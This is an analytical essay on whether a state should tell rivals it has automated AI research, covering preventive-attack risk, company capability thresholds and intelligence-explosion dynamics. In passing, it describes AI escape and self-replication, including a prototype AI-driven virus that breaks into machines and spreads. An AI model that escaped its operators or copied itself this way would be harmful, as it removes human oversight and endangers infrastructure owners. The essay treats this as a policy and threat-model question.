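# Whether telling rival states that AI research has been automated invites a preventive attack

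## The argument for silence and the terms it uses

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the research that produces better AI, with little or no human work. The leading AI companies are working towards it. If they succeed, the result could be an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. A country that got there first might pull far ahead of the others, and partly for that reason some researchers want states to warn each other as AI projects approach dangerous levels of capability. An objection to such warnings is that a state which announces it has automated AI research gives its rivals a reason to sabotage or bomb the project, so it would do better to keep quiet.

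Suppose a laboratory tells its government that its AI systems now choose the experiments, write the code and run the tests, while the human staff only approve budgets and read summaries. No system has escaped and nobody has been harmed. The government's main rival has nuclear weapons and its own AI industry, and as far as anyone can tell, it does not know about the automation. Should the government tell the rival?

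No company had reported getting this far by October 2026, but the possibility is not remote. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from around 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The paper's co-authors, who include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, think governments should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

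### Two kinds of notice, two kinds of attack

If the government tells its rival, it sends a capability notice, a message to another state that an AI project has reached a capability threshold stated in advance, though nothing has gone wrong. Reaching the threshold is a "crossing". An incident notice is a message that an AI system has caused harm or may be about to. The American broadcaster VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal; a message from Washington alerting Canberra to that breach would have been an incident notice. The United States and China also had incidents in mind when they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI emergencies. The experts VOA interviewed suggested triggers such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital, but none of them suggested a crossing.

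The closest published proposal to a capability notice is probably a clause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would have the United States and China notify each other before major training runs (the long computations that produce new models) and before deployments above agreed thresholds. These notices would cover what a state plans to do, not abilities its AI systems have already reached.

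A state that sends an incident notice is admitting a failure, and the receiving state usually has some reason to be grateful, because the danger may be heading towards it. With a capability notice, the sender is reporting a success, and the receiver sees the sender itself as the danger.

A similar distinction applies to attacks. A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The textbook example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. That attack would have been preventive,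 because China did not yet have a bomb and Washington was worried about the threat it would pose some years later.

Much of the writing on AI blurs the distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call an attack on an unfinished AI project "preemptive" because it comes before the project is complete, and Chan and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Both mean preventive attacks in the sense above. The distinction matters because a state can calm a rival that fears an imminent strike by showing that it isn't preparing one, but this does little to reassure a rival that fears what the state will be able to do in three years.

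"Attack" here also includes sabotage, the deliberate disruption of a rival's AI project, whether covert or open, digital or physical. A preventive attack on a laboratory might be only a piece of malicious code that spoils a training run.

### Why states would want capability notices

A capability notice would give the receiving state time. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare plans in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A notice from the state that has automated its AI research would be very good evidence. A rival that received one could, for instance, harden its hospitals and power grid against AI-assisted hacking before more capable systems arrived. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, already urges them to watch for rivals nearing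 dangerous thresholds. With a notice, a government would learn directly what its intelligence services might miss.

The other reason is to avoid misreading. If a government tightens security around a laboratory, redirects chips to it and starts briefing its generals, other states could see this as preparation for almost anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes advance notices and secure channels between officials so that neither side mistakes rapid AI progress for a sign of imminent aggression.

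The argument for silence is about preventive attack, which is driven by fear of a future shift in power, rather than preemptive attack, which is driven by fear of imminent aggression. If a government explains its sudden activity by saying that its AI systems have begun to build their own successors, it can reassure a rival that it is not about to launch missiles, but it also tells that rival that the balance of power may soon change.

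### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for saying nothing goes like this:

1. The automation of AI research signals that the state where it happened may soon gain a great deal of power over its rivals, and gain it fast.
2. It signals this more strongly than other AI crossings do.
3. A rival that believes such a shift is coming has a motive to sabotage or attack the project, and has the means to do it.
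4. A capability notice makes the rival more confident that the crossing has happened.
5. Silence raises the rival's confidence less than a notice does.

On this argument, a state that has automated its AI research does better to say nothing. A duty to notify would therefore fail when it mattered most, because the only states to comply would be those with nothing alarming to report, which would have nothing to lose.

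Premise 1 has a good deal of support but also faces serious doubts. Chan and colleagues write that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. However, IFP, a Washington policy institute, finds that progress towards full automation has empirical support but that how much acceleration would follow is much less well understood. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that even if an intelligence explosion is likely, it is unclear whether the leading state would gain a decisive advantage.

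These doubts are a weaker answer than they seem, because the premise is about what the crossing signals to a rival. They protect the crossing state only if its rival shares them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues of American AI in general that a dramatic shift of power may not be technically possible, but that the risk of preventive action may still rise if adversaries perceive a severe enough threat. A government could be right that its automated laboratory will run into bottlenecks and still be attacked by a rival that thinks otherwise.

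Premise 2 limits the argument to automated AI research. A system that can help design a pathogen endangers both states, and a rival that hears about it need not conclude that it is about to be dominated. Automated AI research, by contrast, might improve AI in general, including its uses in weapons, intelligence and cyberwarfare. If this difference turned out to be small, the argument would count against capability notices of every kind, or against none.

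On the rival's motive in premise 3, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, come close to the premise as written. They think that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, sooner than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be "especially likely", they add, if it were evident that the rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. There is some weak evidence from simulations as well. When Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, reported on exercises about how Washington should respond to human-level AI, the participants who saw an advantage in being first wanted a more aggressive response. (An aggressive response is not necessarily an attack, of course, and people in an exercise are not risking their own cities.)

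Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would carry out a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to picture a government starting a war with a nuclear power over people doing apparently harmless work in an office park. Researchers disagree widely about how probable preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and the RAND Corporation's work on preventive attack at the low end.

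Even that RAND work partly supports premise 4, because its conclusions depend so much on what leaders believe. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash 2025), whose main finding is quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that attack is most likely when leaders believe human-level AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. A capability notice would tell a leader who already held those beliefs that the process had started, and where, though it would not create the beliefs. The word "evident" in the passage from Rendall and colleagues matters for the same reason, since few things would make a rival's crossing more evident than the rival's own official statement.

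On premise 5, Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it, because they use the relevant systems internally first. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks), because a rival can learn so much from energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. These claims are compatible, since a satellite photograph can reveal a data centre but not whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments inside it.

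### What the premises leave out

The five premises don't establish the conclusion, because raising a rival's confidence is harmless unless it changes what the rival does. A rival's attack threshold is the probability of a crossing above which it expects to gain by attacking. The argument holds only if the notice moves the rival from below this threshold to above it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 70%. If silence leaves the rival at 40% and a notice would raise it to 95%, silence prevents an attack. But if the rival's spies have already brought it to 80%, it would attack either way. A rival that would not attack a nuclear power even at 100% has no threshold, so a notice wouldn't make it more likely to attack.

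The argument also assumes that giving notice brings the sender no benefit large enough to make up for the added risk. Avoiding a misreading is one such benefit, and it helps the sender as much as the receiver, because the sender is the one a frightened rival would strike. The final step, about the duty to notify, also assumes that a state would break its promise once keeping it became dangerous. That seems plausible for a government that thinks its laboratories are about to become targets, but less so if other states would probably find out and treat the concealment as a threat in itself.

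### Who has made the argument

Nobody appears to have published the full argument. The version above is an inference from writing on sabotage and preventive war, where the premises occur separately and usually support other conclusions.

Katzke and Futerman come closest to stating the argument for silence. They argue that the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war if any one of three conditions held: its nuclear-armed rivals did not grasp what superintelligence means, they thought their own chances of winning the race were good enough that an attack was not worth the risk, or the United States managed to mislead them about its progress. The third condition is a stronger form of the argument for silence, with active deception in place of non-disclosure. Katzke and Futerman reject it because they think the secrecy would be unlikely to hold, and they conclude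 that both sides should refrain from racing.

Katzke and Futerman also draw on an idea from the study of arms control that looks similar. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman hold that arms treaties are rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the inspected state fears that inspectors will also learn other things, such as which weapons it is using. The argument for silence does not require such a leak, because it holds that even a one-sentence notice with no technical detail would provoke a rival.

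Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of the premises but favour more transparency. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the doctrine that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and they expect a state to lose its AI project if any rival thinks the project an unacceptable risk. They argue that a rival that can inspect data centres will spare those that only run consumer services, and that a state that wants more capable AI can lower the risk of sabotage by accepting verification. This is surely right for a state whose data centres hold nothing alarming. Transparency offers less to the government in the opening case, because its laboratory contains what the inspectors would be looking for.

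Chan and colleagues recommend that countries consider two measures to reduce the risk of conflict: adopting norms for reporting early-warning indicators, and making clear whether and how they would deter another actor from scaling up automated AI research. If a government followed the first recommendation after its rival had followed the second, it could end up reporting the activity its rival had promised to stop.

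## When AI research counts as automated

Before a government can tell a rival that AI systems have taken over its AI research, someone has to define what counts as taking over. No agreement between states appears to do this. Even within the United States, IFP finds that the government and the leading companies have not agreed on any guidelines for handling an explosion in capabilities driven by automated research. The existing thresholds come from three American developers, which set them in their own policies tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous models.

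### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for what it calls AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a single threshold for automated research and development, which a model can meet in either of two ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one level for acceleration and another for automation. These documents use three kinds of conditions: AI does the job of a particular type of worker, speeds up progress by some factor, or can do all of the research without people.

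| Threshold | What has to be true | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Type of worker |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either there is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or AI brings about a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Type of worker, or speed (five times); OpenAI treats either as a sign of full autonomy |
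| Anthropic, automated R&D | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Full autonomy, or speed (two times) |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | The model has helped to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate | Speed (no factor given) |
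| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Full autonomy |

OpenAI's High level can be met with very little automation, since every human researcher keeps their job and gains a good assistant. The superhuman research scientist at the Critical level would involve more automation, but OpenAI doesn't define the term. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI should provide a criterion if the term means more than the narrow superhuman performance AI already shows. This seems right, because an AI agent might write training code faster than any engineer and still propose dull experiments, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that agent would count.

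The speed conditions look more exact because two of them include numbers. OpenAI's example is making the improvement from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks. Anthropic requires only a doubling, but it defines more carefully what must double. It means the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities rather than researchers' productivity, because doubling the research input may not double the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double speed, two years of progress happen in one, and because scaleups multiply, the result is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

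In the same units, a fivefold speedup would come to 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in one year. The comparison is rough because OpenAI doesn't measure its factor this way, but it shows how far apart the two companies' thresholds are. A laboratory progressing three times as fast as before could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's speed condition.

Anthropic requires the doubling to hold against both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. But the company can count a doubling that it expects and has not yet observed. Google's acceleration level has no number, so Google decides what is substantial.

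The full-autonomy conditions come closest to automated AI research in the sense used here, but Anthropic and Google both test for ability. Anthropic asks whether its models would be able to replace its researchers, and Google asks whether a model can do any team's work, so either company could meet its condition while still employing its entire research staff. Google's acceleration level, by contrast, requires that the model has already helped to speed up progress. The two companies' tests also treat cost differently, so an AI workforce four times as expensive as the human one would pass Anthropic's test and fail Google's.

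None of the three companies appears to have changed its definition in the last months of 2026. Google published its current version in April and Anthropic in July. OpenAI's dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

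Anthropic's definition has changed the most. In March 2025 the company had two thresholds for AI research, one of which was fully automating entry-level research work. The policy it adopted in February 2026 referred instead to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified the wording in April (Anthropic 2026).

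In July Anthropic revised the threshold again to address a case in which growth in computing power slows but AI systems compensate, so that progress continues at its old pace but would be far slower without AI. The company decided that this would not count as dramatic acceleration, since the trend might just continue. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

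OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman suggested common capability thresholds for the industry, based on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) and other evaluations. The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Pachocki called for developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress.

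A perplexity threshold would track how capable a model is, whoever did the research, so a laboratory run entirely by people could cross it and a heavily automated one might not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that Pachocki himself accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The figures also miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

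### Acceleration that sustains itself

An intelligence explosion depends on a loop in which better AI systems do more of the research that improves them. The acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in capability yields enough further research to produce a gain at least as large. If each gain is smaller than the last, the loop still speeds up progress for a while, but the effect then fades.

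This example uses an invented scale of capability and research rounds of equal length. A first gain of 10 points lets the AI systems do 20% more research. If every extra 1% of research produces 0.6 points, the next gain is 12 points. That allows 24% more research, which produces 14.4 points, and each later gain is also 1.2 times the one before. The fifth gain is about 21 points and the tenth about 52, and the ten gains total about 260.

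Now suppose research pays off less, because the easy ideas have run out or experiments must wait for chips, and each extra 1% of research yields only 0.3 points. The AI systems are as good at research as in the first case, and the first 10 points still let them do 20% more research. The next gain is 6 points, then 3.6, then about 2.2. Each gain is 0.6 times the one before, so the total never exceeds 25 points, however long the process runs.

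More generally, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before it, the total after *n* rounds is *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), for any *r* other than 1. When *r* is below 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*), which here is 10/0.4 = 25. When *r* is above 1, the total grows without limit. When *r* is exactly 1, the gains stay the same size, so progress continues but doesn't accelerate unless the rounds get shorter. In practice *r* would change. It could start above 1 and fall as chips became the bottleneck, or start below 1 and rise once AI systems took over the last tasks that still needed people.

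Both of these invented laboratories could have fully automated their research, so full autonomy doesn't guarantee an explosion. IFP suggests that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, or that a shortage of data could limit growth. Gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might also fail to carry over to messier work.

A doubling of speed doesn't show that AI research has been automated, because a laboratory could double its pace once by adopting much better tools and then get no faster. This is presumably why Anthropic also requires a trend towards even greater acceleration. Of the published conditions, that one comes closest to requiring a self-sustaining loop, in which advances in AI keep speeding up AI research.

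The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on. If measurements of capability can be wrong by up to 5 points either way, a true second gain of 12 points in the growing case could be measured as anything from 7 to 17, and a true second gain of 6 in the fading case as anything from 1 to 11. A measurement of 9 would fit both. The ranges don't separate until the third gain, so a government that waited to be sure before sending a notice would be reporting a process already well under way.

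### What the companies measure

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter gave no specific evidence for its assumption that the companies were close to fully automating their research, so IFP looked for some. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will happen by 2028. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a simple forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

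The evidence is strongest for software engineering. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete about half the time. IFP estimates that these horizons double roughly every seven months, which is close to the average since 2019. Recent progress has been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's researchers have also found that, given a fixed amount of time, its models now significantly outperform people at making AI training run faster.

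The evidence is less clear for "research taste", the skill of deciding which experiments are worth trying. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, with five to seven days for the work. The gap is striking, but the comparison involved only two people and one problem.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure for August 2026, is the most direct measure of automation. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much of the work its AI model Claude "leads". If those models overrated work by similar models, the result would be too high.

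Even if the 26% is accurate, it is a share of the work, not a speedup. Suppose AI systems did 26% of the work (measured in working time) instantly, and the rest took as long as ever. Research would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumption, AI would have to lead half of the work to double the pace, and 80% to reach OpenAI's factor of five. The assumption is crude, because AI systems can also run experiments nobody would have had time for, and because a shortage of chips can delay everything. But it shows that the index is compatible with the finding of no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that came with Anthropic's September 2026 model.

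In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. "Intern" isn't one of the levels in the *Preparedness Framework*, so it's unclear from the claim which threshold OpenAI thinks it has reached, if any.

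There is no agreement on whether any of this has sped up AI progress overall. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models set a new, steeper trend. Epoch AI, an independent research group, saw no recent speedup in its own benchmarking as of August 2026. The independent measurement should probably count for more, but Epoch can only test models it has access to, and the effects of automation might show up first in models a company uses internally.

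### Why a state could doubt that it has crossed

The laboratory from the opening case has probably crossed Google's automation level if its AI systems cost about as much as a human team, and Anthropic's threshold even if they cost several times more. Whether it has reached OpenAI's Critical level depends on what "superhuman" means, or else on several months of data. If chips are limiting its experiments, it may not have met any of the speed conditions. A government that had promised to report automated AI research could therefore sincerely doubt that the promise applied yet, or claim to doubt it as an excuse for breaking the promise.

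The companies hold most of the evidence that might resolve the doubt. Google may use information about its own progress to judge whether it is near its research thresholds, which is reasonable because no outside group is likely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds that Google's framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

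The critique of OpenAI's red line makes a similar complaint about the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Outside evaluators tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, but none tested for self-improvement. Anthropic, by contrast, says that once it crosses its threshold, it will publish reports on its safeguards that at least one independent expert has reviewed, though Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

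In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its older thresholds for AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. This fairly candid admission suggests that doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold will often be genuine.

Companies also have reasons to resolve the doubt in their own favour, because finding that AI research has been automated could oblige them to halt or delay development. OpenAI has committed to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level of self-improvement until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has promised that if it crosses its threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong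 argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. These rules are sensible, but a company could avoid such a finding without lying, by reading a vague definition narrowly or asking for another month of data.

A government might not hear from its own companies that a threshold has been crossed. Google aims to inform the authorities if a model both reaches one of its critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so Google need not tell Washington, let alone Beijing, about a crossing it believes it has under control. IFP finds that the law requires companies to disclose very little of the information that would show how automated their research is. A bill before Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require reports on models in internal use that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Companies would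 at least have to address the question, though they could still argue about what "materially" means.

IFP wants companies to publish more specific figures, including how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI versus people, how often a human reviews or steps into each type of task, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. A notification trigger based on these figures would be clearer than one based on the word "automated". But the figures change gradually, so two governments would still have to agree on a cut-off, with no obvious place to set it. Without one, a state that says its AI research is not yet automated may be lying or may just be using a different company's definition.

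## Why this crossing might alarm a rival more than others

A government that has decided its AI research is automated, under whichever definition, still has to guess how a rival would react to the news. One premise of the argument for silence is that this news would alarm a rival more than news of any other crossing. Governments and AI developers also worry about other crossings, such as AI becoming able to help people make biological weapons, carry out advanced cyberattacks, escape its operators, or copy itself between machines.

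A rival is less likely to respond to any of these by attacking if the danger threatens both states, since a shared danger gives them a reason to cooperate. If the sender gains power, the rival's response also depends on how much and how soon. Even a frightened rival has little reason to attack unless the attack would undo the crossing or at least delay its effects, and it needs to know what to hit. The answers in the table are rough judgments.

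| Crossing | Is the danger shared? | How large is the shift in power? | How fast is it? | Would an attack reverse it? | Does a notice point to a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes, mostly through terrorism and accidents | Small between great powers | Slow, since someone must still make the pathogen | Hardly, because copies of the model can survive | Only to the developer |
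| Advanced cyberattack | Partly, since criminals could attack either state | Large, and very large if it reaches nuclear forces | Days or weeks | Hardly, because copies of the model can survive | Weakly, because a finished model can run in many places |
| Escape or self-replication | Yes | Little or none | No real shift, though the danger may spread fast | No, once copies have got out | To infected machines, perhaps including the recipient's own |
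| Automated AI research | Partly, through loss of control | Possibly the largest, but disputed | Months to years | Partly, because research needs working data centres | Yes, to a laboratory and its data centres |

### Biological weapons, escape and cyberattack

Terrorists would gain the most from AI that helps with biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Step-by-step guidance from an AI system could make a similar group far more dangerous. A great power would gain less because it already has expert virologists, and a contagious pathogen could easily spread back to the country that released it. A rival notified of this crossing could screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare its hospitals. Bombing the developer would do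 little to protect the rival from a terrorist who already had a copy of the model.

Self-replication is also mostly a shared problem. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics chips to work out how to infect more machines. This ability gives one state no power over another unless it deliberately releases such a virus as a cyberweapon. If a system escaped by accident, the rival would probably rather have help finding the copies than attack the laboratory they came from.

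Cyberattack differs from the other two crossings because a state can aim it at a particular rival. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers might switch digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Attackers have an advantage because infrastructure operators are often slow to fix known flaws. Cyberattack is the only one of the three crossings that could shift the balance between two great powers very quickly.

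### How a six-month lead could grow

The shift in power from automated AI research depends on how far ahead the leading state gets. Suppose two states are six months apart in AI, and automation then makes the leader's research ten times faster while the follower's pace stays the same. After six months, the leader has made as much progress as 60 months of work at the old pace would have produced, and the follower has made 6 months' worth. The gap is then 6 + 60 − 6 = 60 months, or five years. After a year it is 6 + 120 − 12 = 114 months, or nine and a half years.

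If the leader works at *s* times the old pace, the gap after *t* months is 6 + (*s* − 1)*t* months. At only twice the old pace, the gap would be 12 months after half a year and 18 months after a year.

Limited computing power could make the tenfold speedup much smaller, or temporary. Suppose half of all research time goes on experiments that have to wait for chips, and AI systems speed up only the other half tenfold. A ten-day project would then take 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 days, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Alternatively, the leader might get the full tenfold speedup for three months by finding improvements that need few experiments, then fall back to its old pace when these run out.

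| The leader's research | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace as before | 6 months | 6 months |
| Twice the pace | 12 months | 18 months |
| Ten times the pace | 60 months | 114 months |
| Ten times the pace, but half the work waits for chips | about 11 months | about 16 months |
| Ten times the pace for three months, then the old pace | 33 months | 33 months |

At least one company may already be working at about twice its old pace. Researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AI still mostly assists Anthropic's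 researchers, so this is not yet automated AI research. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

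All of these gaps assume that the follower never automates its own research. But the follower started only six months behind, so at its old pace it would reach the same crossing six months after the leader. If it then also sped up tenfold, the gap would stop growing at 60 months of old-pace progress, and the follower would reach each level six months after the leader did. The leader might therefore have a large advantage but only a short time to use it before the follower reached the same level.

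### Whether the lead would be decisive

A five-year lead in AI should frighten a rival only if the leader can turn it into a military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of such advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine or shooting down every missile.

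The case for expecting a decisive advantage starts with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, note that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and these AI researchers would help build better successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, which would roughly equal a million extra researchers. Chan and colleagues think, on preliminary evidence, that such a workforce could overcome both diminishing returns and the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate.

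A shortage of chips might not stop automated research from speeding up AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how AI systems could improve training methods, data and model designs on existing hardware. According to *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a software-only explosion would most likely happen first in the United States and would concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. For Beijing this would be the worst version, because it would be fast and China would get little of the gains.

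The AI systems could then work on developing weapons. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that such systems would solve robotics and make large advances in other sciences within years, and that superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues add that even a moderate acceleration could be enough to outpace rivals.

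Other writers doubt that automation would produce an explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but with diminishing returns. He also cites OpenAI's figures on its internal research tasks from the first seven months of 2026. Without human help, its models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Benchmarks would suggest a task length of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model.

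The 15-minute figure is good evidence that OpenAI had not automated its research by July. But it provides little evidence about how fast progress would be once a company had done so, which is what a rival would want to know after receiving a notice. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is more relevant. If he is right, the acceleration would fade, but the follower could still end up far behind, as in the case where the leader gains 27 months during a three-month burst.

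There are similar doubts about how strong and how fast the loop would be. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to come by. The same article offers a counterpoint from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years.

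*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of AI improving AI takes. If every new generation needed a three-month training run, for example, even a strong feedback loop could complete only four cycles a year.

If progress did have to wait for better chips, the leader would also have to share more of its power. *Three types of intelligence explosion* suggests that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would probably benefit too, because they help make the chips. An explosion that depended on the whole industrial base might heavily involve China. Beijing would have less reason to treat an American crossing as its last chance to act.

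Even a large lead in research takes time to become military power. Chan and colleagues accept that breakthroughs may have to wait for new supply chains, according to MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian news report based on the Guardian's coverage. Suppose a new military drone takes one year to design and two years to mass-produce and deploy. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the whole process still takes about 25 months, down from 36. A rival would have two years to steal the design, copy it or find a defence.

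Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as one of the challenges for an American national AI project, and they leave how to do it as an open research question. Their uncertainty is telling because they are not sceptics about AI and think its present course will probably lead to human extinction.

This uncertainty wouldn't reassure a rival much, though. In *Import AI 473*, Clark describes a RAND Corporation paper that advises the United States to keep its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. Chinese analysts who had just received a capability notice would face the same uncertainty with less information. Premise 1 of the argument for silence therefore seems right in a modest form: automated AI research would signal a real chance of a large and rapid shift in power, but not that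 such a shift was likely.

### Cyberattack as the closest competitor

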